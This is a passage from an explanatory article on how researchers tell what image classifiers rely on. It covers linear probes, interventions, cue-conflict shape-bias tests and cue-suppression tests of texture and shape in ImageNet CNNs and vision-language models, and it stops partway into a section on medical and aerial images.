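# Internal and behavioral evidence about what AI models rely on

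## What it means for a model to rely on something

An image classifier is a program that labels photographs, for example as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labeled examples rather than written rules about what a cat looks like, so even their developers do not know which parts of a picture a trained network relies on. To find out, researchers can gather behavioral evidence by feeding the network chosen pictures and recording its answers, or internal evidence by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

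Around 2020 the two kinds of evidence seemed to contradict each other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested four networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, and all four mostly gave the label that matched the surface. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported on thousands of hours of studying single units inside InceptionV1, where they found units that respond to curves, dog heads and wheels. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, one of the four networks in the texture study. So the same network design, trained on the same collection of photographs, appeared to be a texture classifier in one study and an assembly of shape detectors in the other.

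Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "relies on" means. To define that precisely, we need to know roughly how such a network computes its answer.

### Inside an image classifier

The photographs came from ImageNet, the collection on which researchers have trained and compared image classifiers since the early 2010s. Its standard version has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) suggested that having so many dog breeds could matter, because breeds with similar outlines differ mainly in their coats. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so it can learn to use any cue that helps. A cue is a kind of information in the input, such as shape, texture or color, that could support the right answer.

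The networks in dispute were convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN applies small learned filters across the whole picture, layer after layer. A filter is a little grid of numbers called weights, perhaps five by five. The network lays the grid over one spot, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Then it moves to the next spot and does the same again. For values *x*₁ to *xₙ* under the filter, the result is

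*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*),

where the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant that training also sets. The result *a* is an activation. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input; they change with every picture, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The next layer's filters work on these activations instead of on pixels, which is how a later filter can join several short edges into one long curve. A neuron, in this setting, is one such unit: a filter together with the activations it produces. When people call a neuron a curve detector, they mean that its activation is high where the picture contains a curve and low elsewhere.

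The final classification layer is simpler. It takes the activations *h* from the layer below, computes one weighted sum for each of the 1,000 categories, and turns the sums into probabilities with a standard function called softmax:

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

The earlier layers affect the label only through these sums. If training has given some pattern in *h* almost no weight, removing that pattern would not change the labels, even if it is present for every picture.

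A linear probe is a second classifier of the same form that a researcher attaches to the network from outside. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared the probes to thermometers at many points in a system. The researcher freezes the network, runs many pictures through it, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict some property of each picture from its activations. The property can be the ImageNet category or anything else for which labels exist. If the probe then does well on new pictures, the property is decodable at that layer.

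Alain and Bengio tried this on ResNet-50, a CNN used in most of the studies in this field. Probes for the category were wrong on 94 percent of validation pictures after the first block of layers and on 31 percent after the last. Some of that fall may come from the set-up, because they pooled each filter's output over the picture to keep the probes small, and the last block has eight times as many filters as the first. A layer cannot add information about the picture, since all of it comes from the pixels, but it can change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of the computer code for an image file. The code contains the lion too, but nobody could quickly recognize it there. "Decodable" therefore means decodable by a particular kind of classifier. A powerful enough probe could work out the category from raw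 pixels, as the network itself does, so researchers mostly keep their probes linear.

### Four claims in one word

The claim that a classifier relies on shape could mean at least four things, and some of them can be true of a network without the others.

The weakest claim is that shape is **decodable**, meaning that a separately trained classifier can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. For example, a linear probe may be able to distinguish photographs of a school bus pointing left from those of one pointing right, even though the correct label is "school bus" either way. Hermann and colleagues probed AlexNet, an older CNN, using pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. A probe on its convolutional layers identified the shape correctly 77.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 6.25 percent. AlexNet's own label matched the shape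 on only 19.3 percent of such pictures and the texture on 32.1 percent. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because it was trained on these unusual pictures and AlexNet was not. Still, the activations evidently contained a good deal of shape information that did not determine the label.

A stronger claim is that the network **uses** the information, meaning that altering it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. For a photograph of a fire engine, a researcher would find the activations that represent red, replace them with those for green, and let the network finish running. If the probability of "fire engine" drops, the network was using color. Probing cannot replace this kind of experiment, which is called an intervention study.

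Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both a probe and an intervention on one small model, and the two methods disagreed in both directions. The model was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, then copied activations from a picture with two objects into the model's run on a picture with one. In the middle layers, copying the activations for an object that appeared in both pictures changed the answer from one to two, although a probe could read the count from such patches only poorly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the object patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying them had no effect. The model takes its answer from a separate summary position, and the count has probably already reached that position by the final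 layers, so the correct information left in the patches is no longer used. With one toy model and 20 pairs of pictures, the study is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a probe can read information the model doesn't use at that point, and can fail to read well information that it does use.

A model's **cue preference** is the cue that decides its output when cues disagree. For example, a sofa with zebra-print upholstery has the shape of one ImageNet category and the surface of another, and a classifier has to choose between them. Cue-conflict tests, such as the one by Geirhos and colleagues, measure this preference. The usual score is shape bias, which is the share of pictures classified by shape among the conflict pictures that the model classifies by either shape or texture. This score doesn't show how often the model recognizes either cue. *On the Reliability of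 Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets the shape right on 8 percent of the pictures and the texture right on 2 percent. Its shape bias is 80 percent, the same as that of a model with 80 and 20 percent, though the first model hardly recognizes anything.

**Reliance**, in the strict sense, is how much a model's success on a stated set of inputs depends on a cue being present. Researchers measure it with a cue-suppression test, which removes one cue rather than setting two in conflict. For example, they might smooth away the fur in a few hundred photographs of dogs, leave the outlines alone, and count how many the classifier still gets right. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they suppressed texture in this way. This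 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network can use only texture, but it is consistent with the network preferring texture when texture and shape conflict. A network could label a zebra-print sofa "zebra" and still recognize a blurred gray sofa from its outline, because the blurred picture has no texture that suggests a different answer.

A claim about reliance needs a stated set of inputs because a network may need color to tell a lemon from a lime but not to recognize a bicycle. The claim that the network relies on color cannot be right or wrong unless it specifies which pictures it covers.

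*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the task, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. A rat in a maze might carry detailed information about the texture of the walls in a readable format but have no use for it. In this scheme, linear decoding establishes potential use. Showing actual use generally takes an intervention, although a well-designed change to the input can sometimes support the inference.

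### The dispute around 2020

Geirhos and colleagues named the two positions. The shape hypothesis, which was the textbook view, holds that a CNN combines edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and parts into whole objects, until it can easily identify the object. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that high-level units "appear to learn representations of shapes occurring in natural images", and Yann LeCun and his coauthors described the layers in much the same way that year. Visualizations of the later layers supported this view by often showing object parts, as did one group's finding that networks grouped objects by shape more than by color.

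The texture hypothesis held that CNNs rely more on surface patterns than on an object's overall shape. In support of it, CNNs still classified pictures whose global layout had been scrambled into a texture, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture. Perhaps the most striking evidence came from BagNets, networks whose design limits them to small patches of the picture. In the comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, a BagNet confined to patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions for 86.4 percent of ImageNet pictures, against 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Even with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the figure was 70 percent. So a network can get most ImageNet pictures right by this measure without using how the parts of an object fit together. The BagNet result alone does not establish that an ordinary network, which has no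 such limit, classifies pictures the same way.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "shape". Jarvers and Neumann later sorted the conflicting studies by method in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023). They separate local shape, such as the pointed contour of a cat's ear, from global shape, the arrangement of all the parts. A 33-pixel patch can contain some local shape. A curve detector also responds to local shape, so finding one in a network doesn't show whether the network registers how the parts are arranged. Jarvers and Neumann also observe that some experiments test whether a network can use shape and others test whether it prefers shape, so studies with opposite conclusions may both be correct.

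Olah and colleagues noticed the trouble with vocabulary in 2020. They described a research community divided over whether neurons with a clear meaning exist, and a widespread belief that networks detect nothing beyond texture. They wrote that people struggled to state their position because they lacked clear language to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector. A neuron that activates strongly on every photograph of a dog may be responding to fur, or to a snout below two eyes. The two possibilities look almost the same on ImageNet because nearly every dog in it has both. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to test the neuron on a picture of a fur coat or examine what feeds into it. Olah and colleagues' case for the curve detectors rests partly on examining what feeds into those neurons.

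In 2025 and 2026, Burgert et al. and Kim et al. were still disputing what the original conflict pictures measure, even though the vocabulary had improved.

What a model relies on matters for safety claims, which state that a model will not behave in a specified harmful way under specified conditions. Those conditions usually include some that nobody has tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, that two models can give identical outputs while one depends on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. How each model behaves when conditions change depends on this difference, which their matching test scores don't reveal.

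## Tests that set shape against texture

Most of the behavioral evidence in the dispute comes from one set of 1,280 pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues made for their 2018 study and which researchers still use. They first tried simpler tests, showing people and CNNs photographs of single objects on a white background, then gray versions, black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. Both recognized nearly all the photographs, in color or in gray. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on line drawings.

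This could mean that the networks need texture, or they may fail on line drawings because they have never seen one. They had trained only on photographs, and CNNs tend to fail on pictures that look very different from their training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted pictures that still looked like photographs but had the shape of one object and the texture of another.

Other work from the time reached similar conclusions. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and three colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the surface of another and found that networks tended to classify the image by its surface. Results from BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, had suggested that local information is enough to classify most of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues added a score that anyone could compute for any classifier, and a human score to compare it with.

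### How the pictures and the score work

They made the pictures by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. It takes the layout of one picture and the surface of another and produces a third. A program runs both pictures through a CNN that has already trained on ImageNet. From the layout picture it keeps the activations at a deep layer, which preserve roughly where things are. From the surface picture it keeps only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over all positions:

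*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*a*ⱼₖ,

where *a*ᵢₖ is the activation of filter *i* at position *k*. Adding over positions discards the information about where anything was. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture, step by step, until its activations resemble those of the layout picture and its *G* resembles that of the surface picture. A cat and a patch of elephant skin become a cat-shaped thing in gray, wrinkled hide. ResNet-50's top label for that one was "Indian elephant", at 63.9 percent.

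The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. Five are animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are household objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, clock and keyboard). The textures came from 48 photographs, three per category. For an animal, this was a close-up of its skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph crowded with bottles. Geirhos and colleagues kept only source photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then made five blends for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories are the same in 80 of the 1,280 blends, which leaves 1,200 images whose shape and texture conflict.

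Ten people saw these pictures under neutral instructions, which told them to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the picture for 200, then visual noise for another 200. The noise was meant to cut short further processing in the brain, since a CNN gets only one pass through its layers. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The whole study had nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials. Most of the trials used the conflict pictures, because two more groups of ten saw them, one told to go by shape and the other by texture.

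For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet categories onto the same 16. They then computed

shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture)),

where *N*(shape) is the number of conflict pictures that the classifier labels by shape and *N*(texture) the number it labels by texture. People scored 95.9 percent. AlexNet scored 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16, another CNN of the period, 17.2. These figures vary somewhat with the copy of the network. Hermann and colleagues report that versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 from a different software library scored only 25.3 and 9.2 percent.

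The shape bias formula leaves out any picture that the classifier labels as neither its shape nor its texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues used as their baseline matched the shape on 11.7 percent of the pictures and the texture on 48.4 percent, so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 percent. Out of 1,200 pictures, that makes about 140 shape answers, 580 texture answers and 480 answers that matched neither, so the score leaves out 40 percent of the test. A program that picked among the 16 categories at random would match each cue 6.25 percent of the time, giving it a shape bias of 50 percent, far above ResNet-50's.

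The mapping to 16 categories hides further failures. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test counts the answer as "cat", because rabbits are not on the list. Kim and colleagues scored a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs with the short list and with all the ImageNet labels. With the short list, the networks matched the shape on an average of 20 percent of the pictures and the texture on 30 percent. With all the labels, the averages fell to 4 and 21 percent, so the networks' first choice matched neither cue on about three quarters of the pictures.

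### Why ImageNet networks follow texture

A CNN might rely on texture because its small filters cannot easily learn anything else, or because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of nearly 80,000, and left the labels unchanged. A dog might now have the brushwork of a seascape, so its texture no longer helps identify it. They confirmed this with a BagNet that used patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It had the right label among its top five for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10 percent of the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 79 percent on the repainted pictures, and its shape bias was 81 percent. So the architecture can learn to rely on shape when texture isn't useful.

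Their title also says that more shape bias improves robustness, but the evidence for that is weaker than the title suggests. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, a ResNet-50 trained on both collections had an error score of 69.3, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network. But the one trained only on the repainted pictures scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. Kim and colleagues later measured the shape bias of the network trained on both collections and found it was only about 37 percent. Robustness therefore did not rise consistently with shape bias.

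To look further into the causes, Hermann and colleagues trained new AlexNets and ResNet-50s directly on conflict pictures, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture. The cleanest version used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture, and the best possible accuracy is the same for both. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. The comparison is less certain on the style-transfer pictures, since nobody knows how much of each cue survives the blending. Still, the design of a CNN doesn't seem to stop it from learning shape.

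One cause of models' reliance on texture is random cropping, a routine step in training. Developers usually train on random pieces of photographs, enlarged to full size, and a piece may cover as little as 8 percent of the original. If the photograph shows a large dog, many crops contain fur and few contain the whole outline, so fur is the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues used the center of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

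They then distorted the training pictures in ways that made surface texture a less reliable cue. The table shows ResNet-50's results as they added one change after another. The "neither" column is 100 minus the sum of the two kinds of match.

| Training (changes accumulate) | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
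| + color distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

By the last row, the network follows shape more often than texture, even though it never saw a stylized picture in training. Shape matches more than tripled, so the network got better at recognizing shape in these pictures. Its accuracy on sketches also rose, from 22.4 to 30.5 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where texture helps, fell by 5.5 points.

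Other possible causes of texture bias mattered less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, a mechanism that weighs information from surrounding positions, barely changed shape bias (20.2 percent, against 23.2 for a matched CNN). Training without category labels raised shape bias in some cases. The best such method, SimCLR, reached 37.0 percent, but it heavily distorts its training pictures, and an ordinary labeled network trained with the same distortions reached 40.4 percent. Most of the texture bias seems to come from what the training pictures look like.

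### Objections to the pictures

In the conflict pictures, elephant skin covers the whole frame, including the background, whereas on a real elephant it stops at the animal's outline. Burgert and colleagues argue that this biases the test toward texture, because a CNN adds up local evidence from all over the picture, and evidence for the texture category is everywhere while evidence for the shape is only along the contours.

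The background has a large effect on measured shape bias. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) painted everything outside the object white in the original pictures and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them. Its shape bias rose from 21.4 to 66.3 percent, with no change to the network. The share of pictures it labeled by either shape or texture stayed nearly the same. Shrinking the object to half size raised the shape bias again, to 87.7 percent. Halving an object's size halves its outline but quarters its area, so the smaller object has less texture relative to its contour. In a separate experiment with simple colored, textured and geometric figures, a small CNN preferred whichever cue took up more pixels.

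*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) borrowed a procedure from research on how children learn words. Each trial gives the network a reference picture, a second picture with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The test records which of the two produces activations closer to those of the reference, and every trial counts. As the researchers faded the background to white, shape bias rose steadily in every model, but in the standard ResNet-50 it rose from 2 percent to only slightly above 50 percent. Untrained networks with random weights also showed a shape bias once the background was white, which suggests that some of the effect came from the matching shapes overlapping. When the researchers moved the shapes to random positions, the trained models' shape bias still stayed above chance.

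Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated part of this with a control experiment. They cut texture photographs to the outline of an object and put them on a white background, and the networks still favored texture, though less than before. Wolff and Wolff reply that these cut-outs lose the contours inside the object, such as the line of a leg across a body, which their own version kept. That is a plausible explanation for the different results.

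The background objection holds against the claim that any score below 50 percent makes a network "texture-biased" in general, because the score depends on how much texture the experimenter puts in the frame. The objection is much weaker against the comparison with people, who saw the same full-frame textures for a fifth of a second and still went by shape. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures also mostly went by shape.

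A harder problem is that the "textures" contain shapes. A photograph full of bottles is also full of bottle necks, and style transfer carries pieces of them into the blended image. Burgert and colleagues show a boat whose chair "texture" includes recognizable parts of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to the contour of a chair leg. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this, and their definition of texture allows small local shapes as long as the statistics are the same across the region. Kim and colleagues tested for shape in the texture cue by comparing categories. If the cue contained no shape, the categories that networks find easy by texture should be unrelated to those they find easy from silhouettes or edges, but the two were correlated. Performance on the shape cue tracked performance on edges and had little relation to performance on silhouettes, so the shape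 cue seems to carry local contours better than the overall outline.

This affects how to interpret the result more than whether it holds. A network that labels the image "chair" because of scattered chair legs is still not using the boat's outline. "Local bias" would describe this more accurately than "texture bias", and it would fit the BagNet results just as well.

The human score may also overstate how much people rely on shape, because the answer buttons showed icons that Burgert and colleagues describe as essentially silhouettes. Someone unsure how to classify a cat with elephant skin could match its outline to the icon. People told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70 percent, but they used the same icons, so this result doesn't rule out the icons' influence. Repeating the test with written labels would settle the question.

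Those instructed participants identified the texture correctly only 14.2 percent of the time, according to Hermann and colleagues, not far above the 6.25 percent expected from guessing. Geirhos and colleagues take this to mean that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape. It could also mean that people often cannot tell what the texture is. They had recognized almost all the texture photographs before blending, so the blending may have made the textures unrecognizable to them. The method defines texture by the activations of an ImageNet-trained CNN, so it may preserve what a CNN picks up rather than what people see. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, people named the shape in 78 percent of the conflict pictures and the texture in 42 percent. If people can recognize one cue much better than the other, a comparison will overstate how strongly they prefer it.

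Monkeys are less consistent than people on these pictures. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to tell objects apart. They were right 80 to 89 percent of the time when shape and texture agreed, but only 14 percent of the time on elephant shapes with chair texture. With only two animals, the result is suggestive, but it makes it seem less likely that the near-perfect human score reflects biological vision in general.

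### When the ratio rises and shape recognition does not

Even with perfect pictures, the shape bias score can mislead. It is the number of shape matches divided by the number of shape and texture matches combined, so it rises when a network makes either more shape matches or fewer texture matches. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to work out how far a picture had been turned, then trained a new final classifier on top. Its shape bias was 32.3 percent, against 21.9 percent for the comparison network. But its shape matches were only slightly higher, at 14.2 percent against 13.5, while its texture matches were much lower, at 29.8 percent against 48.2.

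Finding out how common this is requires a test of shape on which a network can't score higher just by relying less on texture. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) built one in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so they differ only in arrangement. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 tries. The BagNets scored near chance, as expected if the patches alone don't reveal which animal is shown.

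Across 86 models, this score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. The two measures differed more clearly under three methods that raised shape bias a great deal but did little for the puzzle score: training on stylized pictures, adversarial training (in which the network practices on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it), and keeping only the strongest activations at each layer. A good part of the gains in shape bias therefore probably did not reflect progress in seeing how an object's parts fit together. Those networks may still have become better at local contours, which the puzzles do not measure.

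In March 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the whole test that uses no blended images. Ten of its categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For the shape pictures, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. The pictures come from 6,000 source photographs. People recognized 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures.

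They also replaced the count of right answers with a ranking. The network orders all of its ImageNet labels from most to least likely, and the measure looks at how high the correct one comes:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct label for picture *i* and *N* is the number of pictures. First place earns 1, second place ½ and hundredth place 0.01. A network that ranked the right label first, second and hundredth on three pictures would score about 0.50. Each network gets one such figure for shape and another for texture. Shape preference is the shape figure divided by the sum of the two, but anyone can now see both parts.

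On the new test, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, almost an even balance, whereas the old test gave it a shape bias of 22 percent. The tests differ more sharply on adversarially trained networks. The most strongly trained version had a shape bias of about 74 percent on the old test, much closer to the human score, but its shape sensitivity on the new test was 0.43, lower than the ordinary network's.

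These separate figures are clearly better for comparing networks, but the benchmark may no longer measure preference, though Kim and colleagues say it does so more precisely. Each picture contains only one cue, so the network never has to choose between shape and texture, and the shape and texture figures come from different categories of object. A network could recognize hourglass outlines and strawberry skin equally well and still go by the skin whenever an hourglass is covered in it. The shape pictures are also line drawings, which raises the earlier concern about unfamiliar kinds of picture, although the networks recognize these better than the blends.

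The validation is also a little circular. Kim and colleagues tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 and cited as support for the benchmark that training methods they expected to promote shape preference did raise it. When they used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of those methods produced a statistically significant increase, so the result depends heavily on the choice of categories.

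### Moving the score with words

All of these studies assume that a network's shape bias is settled once training ends. This is harder to assume for vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) showed the original conflict pictures to more than twenty of these models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and asked which of 16 written options best described each image. Most of the models chose shape more often than texture, with scores from 53 to 74 percent, though none came near the human figure.

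The researchers also asked some models to identify either the shape or the texture in the picture, and had a second language model write new prompts, check the resulting scores and try again. Changing only the wording moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49 and 72 percent. The share of answers that matched either cue changed little, so this was a real shift from one cue to the other, unlike the rotation network's. The automatic search tuned its prompts on the same pictures used for the reported scores, so the range shows what is possible with these pictures and may not carry over to others. Handwritten prompts also had an effect, usually a larger one toward texture than toward shape.

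For the shift to happen, the image network must pass on information about both cues, and the language model must select one. Consistent with this, the three models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave nearly all the probability to a single option. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of the three, had the shape and the texture as its top two answers for only 17.7 percent of the pictures. A reader could not tell from its answers that the other cue had been available.

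A figure such as "72 percent shape bias" describes a model together with a prompt and a set of pictures, not a fixed trait that the model carries from one task to the next. A plain classifier takes no instructions, but its score still rose from 21 to 66 percent when Wolff and Wolff whitened the background. People's scores fell from 96 to about 70 percent when the experimenters asked them to ignore shape. The score is still useful under fixed conditions, where it clearly separates an ordinary ResNet-50 from one trained on repainted pictures, and no objection to the pictures explains that difference away.

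The conflict design can establish, under stated conditions, which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. A network that follows texture can still encode shape, as Hermann and colleagues showed with probes. The design does not establish how much the network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, a limit that *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out.

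## Tests that remove one cue at a time

Cue-suppression tests measure how much a network depends on a cue in ordinary photographs. If a network fails on a photograph of a cat whose fur has been smoothed away, either it relied on the fur or the smoothing made the picture too unlike those it was trained on.

The usual score is

retained accuracy = accuracy on the altered pictures / accuracy on the originals.

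A network that classifies 95 percent of the original pictures correctly and 76 percent of the smoothed versions has kept 80 percent of its accuracy. A low figure suggests that the network relies heavily on the weakened cue, provided that the alteration didn't affect the other cues. It is hard to alter only one cue, and studies that altered the pictures in different ways have reached opposite conclusions about whether networks rely more on shape or texture.

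### How to weaken a cue

Burgert and colleagues weakened shape with patch shuffle, which cuts a picture into a grid of squares and puts them back in random order. In a 3 by 3 grid, each square is about 75 pixels wide and may hold a dog's whole face, so the shuffle mainly destroys the overall layout, which they call global shape. In a 6 by 6 grid, the squares are about 37 pixels wide, and the cuts also go through ears, eyes and wheels. Burgert and colleagues call this smaller structure local shape, though it is debatable whether it is shape or texture.

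The tests weakened texture with two filters. The first, a bilateral filter, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, giving more weight to those that are close and similar in color. Inside a patch of fur, it blends light and dark hairs into one brown. Where the fur meets green grass, the colors differ, so the filter mixes them less and the outline remains. The second, Gaussian blur, weights neighbors by distance alone, so it softens the outline along with the fur. To remove color, the tests used grayscale versions of the pictures.

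They checked these operations with four measures. Local variance is how much brightness varies within small windows, and high-frequency energy is the share of the picture's energy in fine detail. Both stand for texture. For shape, one measure compares the edges in the original and altered pictures, and another correlates the way brightness rises and falls across them. A score of 1 means that nothing has gone. For local variance, for example,

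LV = min(1, *V*(altered) / *V*(original)),

where *V* is the average variance within a window. The table gives the average of the two measures for each cue.

| Operation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture score, whereas patch shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape score. The two scores have no common unit, but nothing here suggests that the operations are equally severe. Patch shuffle's perfect texture score also may not mean that it leaves texture unchanged. Shuffling adds fine detail at the seams between the squares, and the formula caps every ratio at 1, so it counts any increase as no change.

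### People and networks on the same pictures

For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw them with the same brief timing as in the conflict study, but the answer buttons had words instead of icons, and there was a "not clear" button. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table shows retained accuracy for people and some of the networks. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer CNNs, and the CLIP model is a vision transformer that learned by matching pictures to captions.

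| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mostly on local shape. Training also makes a large difference. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, but the newer version was trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 100, with far more heavily altered pictures, and its retained accuracy under the finer shuffle was more than twice as high. New training methods don't guarantee this improvement, since EfficientNet did even worse than the basic ResNet-50.

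The 80 percent for texture comes from an easy test. Burgert and colleagues mainly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and the network only had to tell apart broad categories such as dogs and trucks. When they ran the same operations on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average category kept 62 percent of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24 percent when local shape was weakened. So texture matters considerably more when the network has to tell one breed of dog from another. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, which has a wavy coat, was among the categories that lost the most accuracy from smoothing. Weakening local shape still reduced accuracy more than weakening texture did for 88 percent of categories. The exceptions, which depended unusually little on local shape, included corn, zebras, stone walls and guacamole.

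The figure for local shape has a different problem, because shuffling a picture's squares also creates seams between them. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the seams by copying them from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original, which leaves every part in its place. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54 percent with the seams alone and 7 percent with full shuffling. With a 4 by 4 grid, it scored 81 and 55 percent. The copied seams also interrupt some real contours, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the picture looking strange, but a good part of the drop evidently comes from the cutting rather than the rearrangement. The seams barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91 percent with the 8 by 8 grid, but its score fell to 35 percent when the squares were moved.

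This matters for the comparison of the two ResNet-50s because the newer one's training included pasting rectangles from one photograph into another, which exposed it to many straight, artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such resemblances between training and test images could affect their results. But the newer training seems to have changed more than the network's tolerance of edges. If it had changed only that, the newer network should also have done much better with the seams alone. On the 8 by 8 grid, it scored 55 percent and the older network scored 54. On the fully shuffled pictures, it scored 34 percent and the older network scored 7.

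### Medical and aerial pictures

Suppression needs no blended images, so it also works on pictures that have no obvious "shape" and "texture" categories to combine. Burgert and colleagues used it to compare ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images and pictures taken from above. The data sets have different numbers of categories, so they corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (*A*(altered) − *A*(chance)) / (*A*(original) − *A*(chance)).

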